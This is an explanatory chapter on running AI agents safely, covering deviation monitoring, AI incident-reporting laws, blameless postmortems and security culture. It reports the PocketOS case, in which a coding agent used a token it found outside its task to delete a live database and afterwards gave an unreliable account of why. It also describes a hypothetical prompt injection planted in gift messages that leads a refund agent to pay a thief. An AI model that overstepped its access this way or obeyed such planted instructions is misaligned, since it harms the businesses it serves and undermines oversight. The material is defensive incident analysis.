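Unlike a pilot, who knows when something has gone wrong and can usually say why, an agent may not detect its own mistakes. It also makes far more small mistakes than anyone could report. Suppose the refund agent makes five tool calls for each of its 2,000 daily emails, and a tenth of those calls deviate slightly from the intended procedure. The shop would then have 1,000 deviations a day, which would take about 33 hours to read at two minutes each.

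Many airlines collect data from routine flights and use software to flag unusual events, such as a landing approach that was too fast, instead of asking pilots to report every small deviation. For agents, this is a better model than a reporting form. The harness can count each kind of deviation and alert someone when a count jumps. For example, an agent might try to open the wrong customer's order about three times a day, and the database blocks it each time. If these attempts are independent, nine or more in one day would happen by chance only about once every nine months, so nine is a reasonable alert threshold.

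If the shop sets 100 alerts this way, one will go off by chance every two or three days, and staff may learn to ignore them all. Attempts also aren't fully independent, because one confusing email can cause several. The shop should therefore count emails rather than tool calls, and set alerts only for deviations that could do real harm. A payment without an order lookup should be reported every time, however common it is.

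Counts cover only deviations that somebody thought to define. The champion may find others while reconstructing refunds each week, and people's own reports are still useful for problems that software has no category for. For example, a support worker might notice that five customers with different names described the same broken vase in almost the same words.

### Who must report to the authorities

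Most teams that build agents don't have to report incidents under the new US state AI laws, which apply to companies that train the largest models. The laws don't cover the shop, which only rents a model. The table shows the reporting rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
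| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above the same threshold | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Developers above the same threshold | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for listed uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring | Usually 15 days; ten for a death; two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 at the earliest for most |
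| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay | August 2025 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority. Each law also has extra rules for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

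*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is loss of control over a model, and the second is theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but both count only if someone is hurt. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed, so the law covers very few near misses.

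The state's reporting requirement didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. KQED attributes this partly to the exclusion for tests. That exclusion is worded more narrowly than KQED suggests, because it covers tests meant to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. But nobody died, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

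The deadlines also start only when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly will have less to report. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was "taken aback" by how long OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had taken to detect their models' behaviour.

In California, developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially through a state portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. In 2025, an expert report for California had suggested a more open system, a public registry similar to those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap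 for Frontier AI Policy*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists how to triage incident information as one of the choices California faces in putting the law into practice.

New York's final version of the RAISE Act uses most of California's definitions but sets a different deadline, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety framework. That framework must cover how they identify and respond to incidents. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

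SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Covered employees are only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer in another role who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois defines covered employees similarly.

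California may soon tighten its incident-reporting rules. In November 2026, a panel convened by the governor recommended a 48-hour reporting deadline, a wider range of reportable incidents, and protection for contractors and former employees. These are proposals for legislators, who return on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

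The EU's rules affect more ordinary businesses because they cover some AI systems based on their use rather than the size of the model. Serious incidents that must be reported include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU agreed in 2026 to delay most of the high-risk rules, so the reporting duty will apply to few systems until they take effect. An agent that handles refunds would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants would.

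Older laws still apply to the shop. If its agent discloses European customers' addresses, the shop generally has 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the shop learns of the leak on Friday evening, it has until Monday evening, so the incident plan should list each deadline and someone who can meet it over a weekend. Contracts with the payment company and the model's supplier may set other deadlines.

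### Shared incident databases

Public databases let teams learn from other organizations' failures, but mostly from those reported in the news. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Meta case, *Incident 1471* (2026), is based on a single press article. Incidents generally need to have been reported elsewhere before the database includes them, and it has traditionally recorded harm rather than near misses.

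The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news coverage. Its entry *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although The Information had only compared Meta's tool to OpenClaw. Someone searching for OpenClaw incidents would therefore count one too many. Anyone who added up both databases would also count the Meta case twice.

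Incident databases that depend on press reports overrepresent famous companies. Suppose famous companies have ten agent incidents a year and journalists report half of them, while small firms have 1,000 and journalists report one in a thousand. The database would then contain five incidents from famous companies and one from a small firm, even though small firms had 100 times as many.

The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells products that protect companies from such damage, so it has a reason to look hard for cases and to define them broadly. Even if every listed case is valid, the count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many failures their owners didn't report.

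The shop can still draw scenarios from the databases. Once a quarter, the security champion could pick three cases and ask what would have happened if the refund agent had been involved. For the Meta case, the champion might check whether a support worker could change access to customer data on the agent's advice alone.

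## Blameless postmortems for agent failures

An incident report records that something went wrong with the refund agent, but the shop also needs to know why in order to prevent a repeat. The people who can best explain the cause are often the ones who made a mistake. A blameless postmortem is a written analysis of the conditions that allowed an incident, and it does not punish people for honest error. This analysis is harder for agents because a failed run may not fail again when repeated, and an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable.

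### Why blame hides the facts

In *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) argues that the threat of prosecution doesn't stop people from making errors, only from reporting them. He cites a Dutch case in which incident reports fell by half after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. In New Zealand, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recorder from a fatal crash in 1995, and pilots soon began disabling the recorders on their flights.

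People also keep quiet about mistakes when they don't face the threat of prison. Dekker describes an anaesthetist who picked up the wrong vial from a drawer where two vials with yellow labels and yellow caps lay side by side. The patient was not harmed. When the anaesthetist told colleagues, they turned out to have made the same mistake and to have known how dangerous it was, but none of them had spoken out.

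Prosecution is much harsher than a bad performance review, so a software company can't use the Dutch figure to estimate how many reports it would lose by reprimanding its developers. The anaesthetists' silence is probably closer to what happens in an office.

John Allspaw helped bring these ideas to software with a 2012 essay for the online marketplace Etsy, which he republished on his blog, Kitchen Soap (2013). The essay describes a cycle that starts when a company punishes an engineer for an outage. Other engineers then trust their managers less and leave out details that could get them into trouble. As a result, the managers know less about how people really do the work, faults stay hidden, and the next outage becomes more likely. Etsy therefore lets engineers describe what they did, saw, expected and assumed without fear of punishment. Allspaw assumes that whatever they did made sense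 to them at the time, since otherwise they wouldn't have done it. The people running the postmortem have to find out why it made sense.

Suppose the refund agent pays a thief seven refunds of $200 one Saturday night. Two days earlier, a developer had let the agent read the gift messages that customers write at checkout, and the thief put instructions in several of them. A postmortem that stops at the developer's carelessness may miss other causes. The developer may know that gift messages sit in the same part of the database as delivery addresses, that the intake form listed all of this as "orders", and that the rules for change review mention tools and prompts but not database fields. The shop will learn this only if the developer feels safe enough to explain it.

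### From trigger to follow-up

Google made postmortems a routine part of site reliability engineering, its term for keeping large online services running. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in one of Google's handbooks, compares a good and a bad postmortem of the same outage.

Before anything goes wrong, a team should decide what triggers a postmortem, or people will argue about it while they are tired and embarrassed. Google lists common triggers such as any loss of data, an outage above a set threshold and a failure that monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in the event can also ask for one. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes postmortems after significant incidents with surprising outcomes. Surprise is a useful trigger for agents because an agent can do something baffling that costs only $3.

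The people involved then meet and build a timeline. Somebody who doesn't manage any of them should lead the meeting, since Dekker advises keeping an incident separate from anything that looks like a performance review. Allspaw's essay had no practical advice on running such meetings, so Etsy (2016) followed it with a guide to leading them.

In the gift-message case, the timeline starts on Thursday at 15:10, when the developer's change goes live. The agent issues the first false refund at 21:04 on Saturday. The fifth, at 21:31, takes the 24-hour total past $4,000 and triggers the alert call to the support worker on duty. The support worker disables the agent's account at 21:40, after two more refunds. The timeline should also include what people believed. For example, the support worker had seen an odd email at 21:15 but assumed a colleague had already checked it.

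Next, the team lists the conditions that contributed and asks whether the money would still have left without each one. The team also records what worked, such as an alert that phones a person, and where the shop was lucky. On that Saturday, the alert came sooner because honest refunds had already brought the total to $3,100. On a quiet day with a total of $1,500, it would have come only after the thirteenth false refund.

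Many postmortems fail in their list of actions. In Google's example of a bad postmortem, every action has the same priority, only one has a tracking number, and one is essentially to make people less prone to error. In the good example, each action has an owner, a priority and an end state that somebody can verify. At the shop, "Be more careful with new fields" would not meet that standard. A better entry is "The order lookup returns only fields on an approved list; payments engineer; by Thursday". A tester can then put instructions in a gift message and confirm that they never reach the model.

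Before publication, someone from another team reviews the draft for gaps and for sentences that blame a person. Google's example of a good postmortem came out less than a week after the incident closed and included a glossary for readers in other teams. Its bad example appeared after four months, and only the team had access to it. The shop should send its postmortem, like its red-team findings, to the owners of all its agents. On each action's due date, someone other than its owner checks that the fix is live.

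### Running the failure again

A single odd failure is harder to investigate than an attack that has worked seven times, because it may be hard to reproduce. Suppose the refund agent once refunded a $180 order when the customer had only emailed to ask where the parcel was. In ordinary software, an engineer would repeat the steps to see the bug, then repeat them after the fix to confirm that it was gone. But when the developers rerun this email 20 times, the agent answers correctly every time.

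Rerunning a failed case 20 times without seeing the mistake again proves very little. If the agent makes the mistake in 3 per cent of runs, 20 reruns will miss it about 54 per cent of the time. The team should therefore run the case a few hundred times and report a failure rate. If the agent wrongly refunds an order in 6 of 200 runs, the measured rate is 3 per cent, and the true rate probably lies between about 1 and 6 per cent. The postmortem should include these numbers rather than just "reproduced" or "could not reproduce".

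The rate applies only to this kind of email. If the shop gets ten such emails a week, it can expect a wrong refund about once every three weeks. That estimate helps the team decide how much effort to put into fixing the fault.

The team can also test suspected causes by rerunning the agent with one condition removed at a time. Suppose the customer's order has a long delivery note that mentions an earlier refund, and the agent makes no mistakes in 200 runs without the note. If the note made no difference, a gap at least this large between the two sets of runs would occur only about 3 per cent of the time, so the note probably contributed. If the team restores the previous system prompt and still sees five wrong refunds in 200 runs, the recent edit to the prompt was probably not the main cause.

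A fair rerun needs the same model version, settings, memory and order records, which the shop will have only if it saved them at the time. The harness also has to be connected to a working copy of the database, because a recording has no reply for an order that the agent didn't look up on the original day. The copy's credentials must not give access to any real system, especially if the team is investigating a deletion.

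Sometimes the failure never recurs, or the supplier has withdrawn the model. The postmortem can still be useful, because the limits around the agent don't depend on chance the way the model's behavior does. An engineer can send the payment system a refund request for an order with no complaint and see whether it pays. If it does, the shop can fix the payment system without knowing why the model requested the original refund.

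### What an agent's explanation is worth

When people ask an agent why it did something, the answer is often fluent and apologetic. But the model generates that answer afterward from the text of the session, its instructions and the question. The answer is not a record of what happened inside the model when it acted.

Models may have some access to their own internal states. *Cursor introduces a new model built for agents*, a newsletter, summarises an experiment in which Anthropic inserted activity patterns representing a concept, such as bread, into its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The models correctly recognised the concept only about 20 per cent of the time, though newer models may do better. Recognising an inserted concept is also a different task from explaining why an agent chose one action over another twenty steps earlier.

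An investigator can use the agent's explanation of a failure as an unverified lead and compare parts of it with the logs. If the agent claims that it looked up the order first, the investigator can check the log for that lookup. Claims about motives, such as "I assumed the manager had approved it", can't be checked this way.

The team can at least test how much the explanation depends on the question. It could ask 20 copies of the session "Why did you do that?" and see whether the reasons change. Agreement wouldn't prove the reasons right, since every copy could produce the same plausible story. A tougher test is to edit a copy of the session so that a support worker issued the refund, then ask the agent why it issued it. If the agent apologises and gives reasons, its apology for the real refund is also weak evidence of why that refund happened.

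Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward, because the earlier reasoning can't be a response to an accusation. It may still leave out things that influenced the decision.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, published an angry account on X the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

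According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database) at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program give Railway commands, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the live data was gone and the backups appeared to be too.

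Crane told Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, he still didn't know whether the data was recoverable. PocketOS had meanwhile restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Many headlines focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had checked nothing, and had violated every principle it was given. Railway's account confirms the command itself, and the session should show whether anyone had asked for a deletion. But nobody can check whether the agent "guessed" anything, and its ability to repeat its rules afterwards doesn't show that they played any part in its decision.

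The agent's confession may even overstate its fault. The rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command. The more useful finding may be that the rule didn't cover what the agent did, but a reader who accepts the confession would conclude that the agent broke a clear rule.

Railway did recover the data, and both Crane and Railway confirmed this, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Crane said the restoration took less than 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, found out. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete and reproduces Crane's announcement, dated 27 April; ABC puts it a day earlier.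 Reports that repeat only the first account, such as Techzine's, say that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data. Neither Railway nor Crane has explained how PocketOS combined the recovered database with bookings made while it was running on the old copy.

### Where the accounts differ

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account, which matches Crane's on the command, the token and the lack of any confirmation. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Abdelwahab writes that the API had always carried out any authenticated request. Yet by Crane's account, Cooper's first reaction was that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". If that account is accurate, even the chief executive didn't know about a risk to every customer with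 such a token.

The two sides disagree about whether the backups were deleted. Crane relied on Railway's documentation, which stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Backups that nobody can find are of little use to a business with customers waiting at the counter.

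Crane also claimed that Railway's tokens could not be limited by environment or by operation, which made every token "effectively root". Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the form for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. As of December 2026, Railway's *Public API* documentation lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace and one environment. None of these is limited to one kind of operation, though users can grant outside apps narrower permissions.

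Crane was therefore wrong about environments but seems to have been right about operations. A token that changes a live service's domains has to work in the live environment, and nothing in the documentation suggests that it couldn't also delete the live database. Choosing the narrowest ordinary token might therefore not have protected PocketOS.

Cursor's account is missing. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and ABC had asked both for comment. Crane points out that Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy live systems. Without Cursor's logs, outsiders can't tell whether those guardrails were off, or were on but failed to detect a deletion inside an ordinary web request.

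### Ranking the fixes

A joint postmortem would list the conditions each company could have changed. The table ranks possible actions by how well they would work if a model made the same mistake again.

| Condition | Action | Who could take it | If the model errs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's only recent backups were with the provider that held the live data | Keep a daily copy in a separate account that no agent can reach, and practise restoring it | PocketOS | Holds; PocketOS loses at most a day of data |
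| The API deleted the volume immediately | Keep deleted volumes and their backups for 48 hours | Railway | Holds if somebody notices in time |
| The agent could read a live credential | Run the agent in a sandbox that contains no live credentials | PocketOS | Holds until somebody copies another key into the sandbox |
| A token for domains could delete databases | Offer tokens limited by operation, and use them | Railway, then PocketOS | Holds for this token, but not for one that needs the power to delete |
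| Nobody had to confirm the deletion | Send the request to a person through a channel the agent can't use | Railway or Cursor | Depends on whether the person reads it |
| The agent treated deletion as a way to fix a mismatch | Reword its instructions | PocketOS or Cursor | May fail, as the existing instructions did |

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced a 48-hour delay before volumes deleted through the API are erased, and Abdelwahab says Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. This would have made PocketOS's accident a short interruption. But 48 hours may be too short for a business that closes at weekends. If its data were deleted on a Friday afternoon, as PocketOS's was, the period would end on Sunday afternoon, and the business might not notice until Monday. This is a good reason to keep a separate copy as well.

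None of these actions would have shortened the wait for an answer. Most of the disruption came before Crane and Cooper were in touch, while Railway apparently had what it needed to restore the data. Railway could publish a deadline for a first answer and an emergency contact who has the authority to start a recovery. PocketOS could keep that contact in its incident plan.

Teams tend to choose the option in the last row of the table first, because it is free, takes five minutes and seems to address the cause. Allspaw warned against the same habit in cases of "human error", where companies would retrain or fire the engineer and consider the matter closed. Replacing the model is like firing the engineer. It may well be worth doing if the new model makes fewer mistakes, but the new model would have found the same token and the same API. A team that wants to change the prompt should do so, and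 then keep asking why one bad decision was enough to delete everything.

### Does blamelessness excuse negligence?

Some readers thought PocketOS had been careless. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* questioned why the company stored the token in its code at all. If a postmortem doesn't punish people for such things, a sceptic might ask what would stop them from doing it again.

In aviation, a just culture usually has limits. ICAO's *Retributive vs Restorative Just Culture*, slides from the UN's civil aviation agency, quotes a definition that protects decisions that fit a person's experience and training, but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. A support worker who takes a bribe to approve refunds would go through the shop's ordinary disciplinary procedure, whatever the postmortem finds.

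Dekker thinks such definitions hide the hard part, which is deciding what counts as gross negligence. Whoever decides already knows how badly things turned out. Even a deliberate breach of procedure can be ambiguous, since people constantly adapt written rules to get their work done. Dekker therefore cares more about who draws the line than about where it is. He wants people who do the same job to take part in the decision, and he doesn't think the direct manager should necessarily be the first to deal with the person involved.

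In the rare cases where somebody at the shop suspects misconduct, two engineers from other teams could advise the head of engineering in a meeting separate from the postmortem. For the PocketOS token, they would probably ask whether another competent developer could have done the same. The answer is likely yes, since Railway admits that the form made the broadest token easy to choose. Punishing the developer would not change the form, so the next developer would face the same problem.

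People are still accountable for their mistakes in a blameless postmortem. Under Allspaw's approach, the engineer who made the mistake has to explain it in detail and help fix it, which is more demanding than accepting a reprimand in silence. In his book *Just Culture*, Dekker also distinguishes asking which rule somebody broke from other ways of holding people to account.

The objection still has some force when the same person ignores the same clear warning several times. The shop should then use the postmortem to find out why the warning didn't work, but it may also have to remove that person's access to live systems. Confidentiality should have limits too, because, as Dekker acknowledges, protecting reports can keep information from people with a right to it, such as patients and their families. If the refund agent disclosed a customer's address, the shop should tell the customer what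 happened, even if it withholds the developer's name.

### When a company explains its own product

Individuals need protection from blame because they can lose their jobs for telling the truth. Companies have different reasons to be evasive, namely keeping customers and avoiding lawsuits. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he published his account.

Cooper told ABC that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" that somebody had "granted" a token with full permissions. The agent did behave badly, but the phrase downplays Railway's part, and "granted" is misleading. According to Railway's own changelog, the agent found the token on a developer's machine. Amazon's "user error" explanation for the Kiro outage similarly shifted attention from the product to the customer. Cooper did also mention the missing delay, and Railway fixed it within days.

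Crane's account has the opposite bias. It ends with five minimum requirements, all for vendors. The list doesn't include keeping live tokens away from agents or storing a recent backup elsewhere, although Crane does advise other Railway customers to check their tokens and backups. He couldn't yet have known that the data would be recovered, which probably explains much of the tone.

A quick test of a company's postmortem is whether it lists a change that the company itself will make and that a customer can verify. Abdelwahab's post passes, because anyone with a Railway account can delete a test volume and see whether it can be recovered. The post is much weaker as a record of events, because it has no timeline, doesn't explain why Railway took so long to tell Crane that recovery was possible, and spends many paragraphs recommending Railway's own agent and tools.

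Railway's report on a later incident is more like a proper postmortem. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in October in which an intruder decrypted settings from up to 1.85 per cent of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. The report, published within three weeks, shows that engineers noticed the attack at 13:58 on 20 October, six and a half hours after the first exploit at 07:28. It also covers the entry points, the recovery and the work still outstanding. Railway could have given the PocketOS deletion the same treatment, although the attack was a different kind of event and security breaches often come with legal duties to inform customers.

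When several companies contributed to a failure, the customer can ask each of them the same questions, such as what its system received, what it did and when, and which of its controls could have stopped the action. Suppliers will not always answer. The customer could require answers in its contracts, though a small customer has little bargaining power. If the model's supplier refuses to provide logs, the postmortem should record this part of the cause as unknown rather than rely on the agent's own explanation.

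### Do postmortems prevent repeats?

A postmortem can't prevent anything if nobody carries out its actions. Google warns that teams often forget actions that aren't formally tracked, and that if a company rewards people for writing postmortems but not for finishing the work, it will accumulate postmortems with unfinished actions. Google holds "FixIt" weeks twice a year, in which the engineers who close the most postmortem action items win small prizes. Rewarding the number of items closed may encourage people to close easy ones first, so the shop might do better to link its most important actions to the agent's permissions. For example, if the approved list of fields isn't live by Thursday, the refund agent's daily cap could drop from $5,000 to $1,000. The cap would stay there until the list is live, which gives the product manager a reason to care about the deadline.

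Google's evidence that postmortems work comes mostly from its own experience. Its chapter describes an outage that resembles the PocketOS deletion, although no AI was involved. Engineers were retiring a rack of machines and ran the disk-wiping program a second time because a later step had failed. The list of machines to wipe was now empty, since the first run had already wiped them. The program treated the empty list as an instruction to wipe every machine of that type, and within minutes it had erased all of them worldwide.

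Few users noticed, because Google's main data centres had enough capacity to take over while engineers spent two days reinstalling the machines. The engineers then spent several weeks adding checks to the program. Three years later a similar incident occurred, and Google reports that the earlier fixes greatly reduced its impact. This suggests that a postmortem can be worthwhile even when a similar failure happens again. But Google chose the example for a chapter that recommends postmortems, and nobody knows how the later incident would have gone without the earlier postmortem.

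Research on just culture leaves the same gap. The title of a 2022 paper by Turner, Dekker and colleagues reports better recommendations under restorative just culture, which focuses on repairing harm and trust rather than punishing rule-breakers. Better recommendations ought to help, but they are not the same as fewer incidents. De Boer and Kaptein, who are sympathetic to the approach, call the evidence for its economic benefits anecdotal.

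A small company probably can't tell from its own figures whether postmortems reduce repeat incidents. If it averages four repeat incidents a year, it would have two or fewer about one year in four even if postmortems had no effect, so a drop to two in the year after it starts writing them is weak evidence. Companies also tend to adopt postmortems after an unusually bad period, when the number of incidents would probably fall anyway. A large company could run a fairer test by choosing at random which minor incidents get a full postmortem and which get only a quick fix, then comparing how often the incidents in each group recur.

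## Leadership, incentives and measuring whether the culture works

Postmortem actions, security champions' hours and board reviews all take time from product work, and leaders decide which comes first when a deadline is close. The budgets, targets and promotions they approve usually influence teams more than what they say about security.

### What happens to someone who delays a launch

Suppose the refund agent will save the shop 100 hours of staff time a day, worth $2,500 at $25 an hour. The daily cap isn't ready, and waiting two weeks for it would cost $35,000. Without the cap, the agent could lose up to $400,000 in a day, so the delay pays for itself if it removes a 9 per cent chance of one such day. But the $35,000 shows up in this quarter's figures, and the prevented loss never will. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a good reason to launch without the cap.

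When a reviewer or champion holds a release, the head of engineering can move the team's target date by the same number of days. They can also add a question to the promotion form about a risk the candidate raised, and give credit even if the worry proved mistaken. Staff will also notice what happens to the first person who delays a launch. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over its researchers' safety concerns. Those researchers' next performance reviews would be better evidence about OpenAI's culture than the halt itself.

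Adoption targets, such as the one Amazon reportedly set for its developers' use of AI, can undo good incentives. If the shop wants the refund agent to handle 90 per cent of refund emails, support workers will start sending it the difficult claims that a person should decide. A second target, such as a maximum share of wrong refunds, would make that less tempting.

Budgets matter because a tool is of little use if nobody has time to act on its results. *Integrating DAST in Kanban and CI/CD* (Thool and Brown, 2024) describes a 23-person team that manages logins for an organisation. Thool worked in the team for three months while it adopted software that attacks a running web application to find weaknesses. The team wanted to run these scans in its automated release process but settled for one a quarter to protect its development schedule. It also settled for fixing only medium and high-severity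 alerts, because nobody had time for the rest. Ignoring minor alerts may have been reasonable, but a fault introduced just after a scan could go unnoticed for three months.

Larios-Vargas and colleagues used a behavioural model in which people adopt a practice only if they want to do it more than whatever competes with it at that moment. The model helps explain why a developer who sincerely cares about security may still skip an eval to meet a Friday launch.

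### How shortcuts become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Earlier shuttles had returned with damaged seals, and each time engineers and managers had judged the damage acceptable, partly because the shuttles had survived it. In Vaughan's account, their idea of an acceptable risk shifted a little with each flight, and few people knowingly broke the rules.

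*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies that idea to AI agents. Rehberger argues that companies let agents take consequential actions as if a model's output were reliable, although models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved. This usually goes well, so the companies become less careful or drop human oversight. They "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

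At the shop, this might begin before a sale, when a reviewer approves a prompt edit without reading it. Nothing goes wrong, so a month later the team skips the eval for an edit that looks small. In spring, an engineer raises the daily cap to $20,000 for a busy weekend, and nobody lowers it again. Each shortcut seems minor compared with the last, but nobody would have agreed to all of them at once.

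A quiet period is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Suppose the team thinks it equally likely that a shortcut is harmless or that it causes a serious loss in 1 per cent of weeks. Even if the shortcut is dangerous, there is a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that 50 weeks will pass without a loss. After those 50 weeks, the probability that the shortcut is harmless is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.61) ≈ 0.62

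or 62 per cent, up from 50. After almost a year without trouble, most teams would probably feel much surer than that.

Rehberger argues by analogy and doesn't measure how often companies drop their checks. But his argument fits the finding that people who reviewed agents' code changes approved more of them and commented less over time. Willison worried in the same post that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused economic harm large enough to make headlines.

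The shop can notice the drift by comparing the agent's current settings with the ones the board approved, instead of with last month's. New employees can help too. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* describes an otherwise very pleasant company where people considered it normal to lose perhaps half of new hires within a year. The shop could ask each new developer, after a month, what surprised them about how the team handles its agents.

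### Microsoft's overhaul

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft email accounts belonging to more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a Microsoft key from 2016 and used it to forge proof that they had logged in. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put it off. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open business accounts too. The State Department discovered the intrusion with an alert it had built on a log that Microsoft offered only to customers who paid extra.

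The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel with members from industry, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". The panel pointed to a series of avoidable errors, controls that other cloud providers had and Microsoft lacked, and a separate break-in by another country's hackers. Microsoft had also published an inaccurate explanation of how the hackers got the key used in the 2023 intrusion. It admitted this to the panel in November 2023 but corrected the public version only in March 2024, after repeated questions.

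Experts who judge a culture after a disaster can easily give too much weight to the errors that led to it. The comparison with other providers is stronger evidence, because those companies faced similar threats and made different choices. The late correction may be the strongest evidence, since no technical obstacle explains why it took four months to fix a blog post.

The panel recommended that Microsoft's chief executive hold senior officers accountable for security reforms, and that the company consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved. Microsoft had already started its Secure Future Initiative in autumn 2023. In May 2024, according to GeekWire, it also tied part of senior executives' pay to progress on security and placed a deputy chief information security officer in each product group. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees to "do security"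 whenever it conflicted with another priority, even if that delayed new features.

That August, Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review. Reviews affect bonuses, but the company didn't specify how much the new priority would count. Verdict's *Microsoft links security accountability to employee promotion according to internal memo* reports that employees who fail to be proactive could miss promotions and pay rises. The policy at least covers the product managers who decide when to launch. But employees can add their own goals to the security priority, and some will probably choose easy ones. A deputy security chief inside a product group knows its products well, but is also more exposed to pressure from its deadlines.

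The latest results come from Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). Three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. Microsoft had 28 objectives in November 2025, so if the number hasn't changed, ten were further behind. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds more detail:

| Result, July 2026 | What it leaves open |
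|---|---|
| Login checks that resist phishing protect 99.97 per cent of pairs of users and devices | Who has the rest; in every million pairs, 300 remain unprotected |
| Microsoft removed 1.4 million unused apps | How many remain, and how quickly new ones accumulate |
| Default settings stop 83 per cent of software build systems from fetching unapproved packages | Whether the other 17 per cent build the most important products |
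| More than 99 per cent of full-time employees completed mandatory training | Whether anyone behaves differently afterwards |

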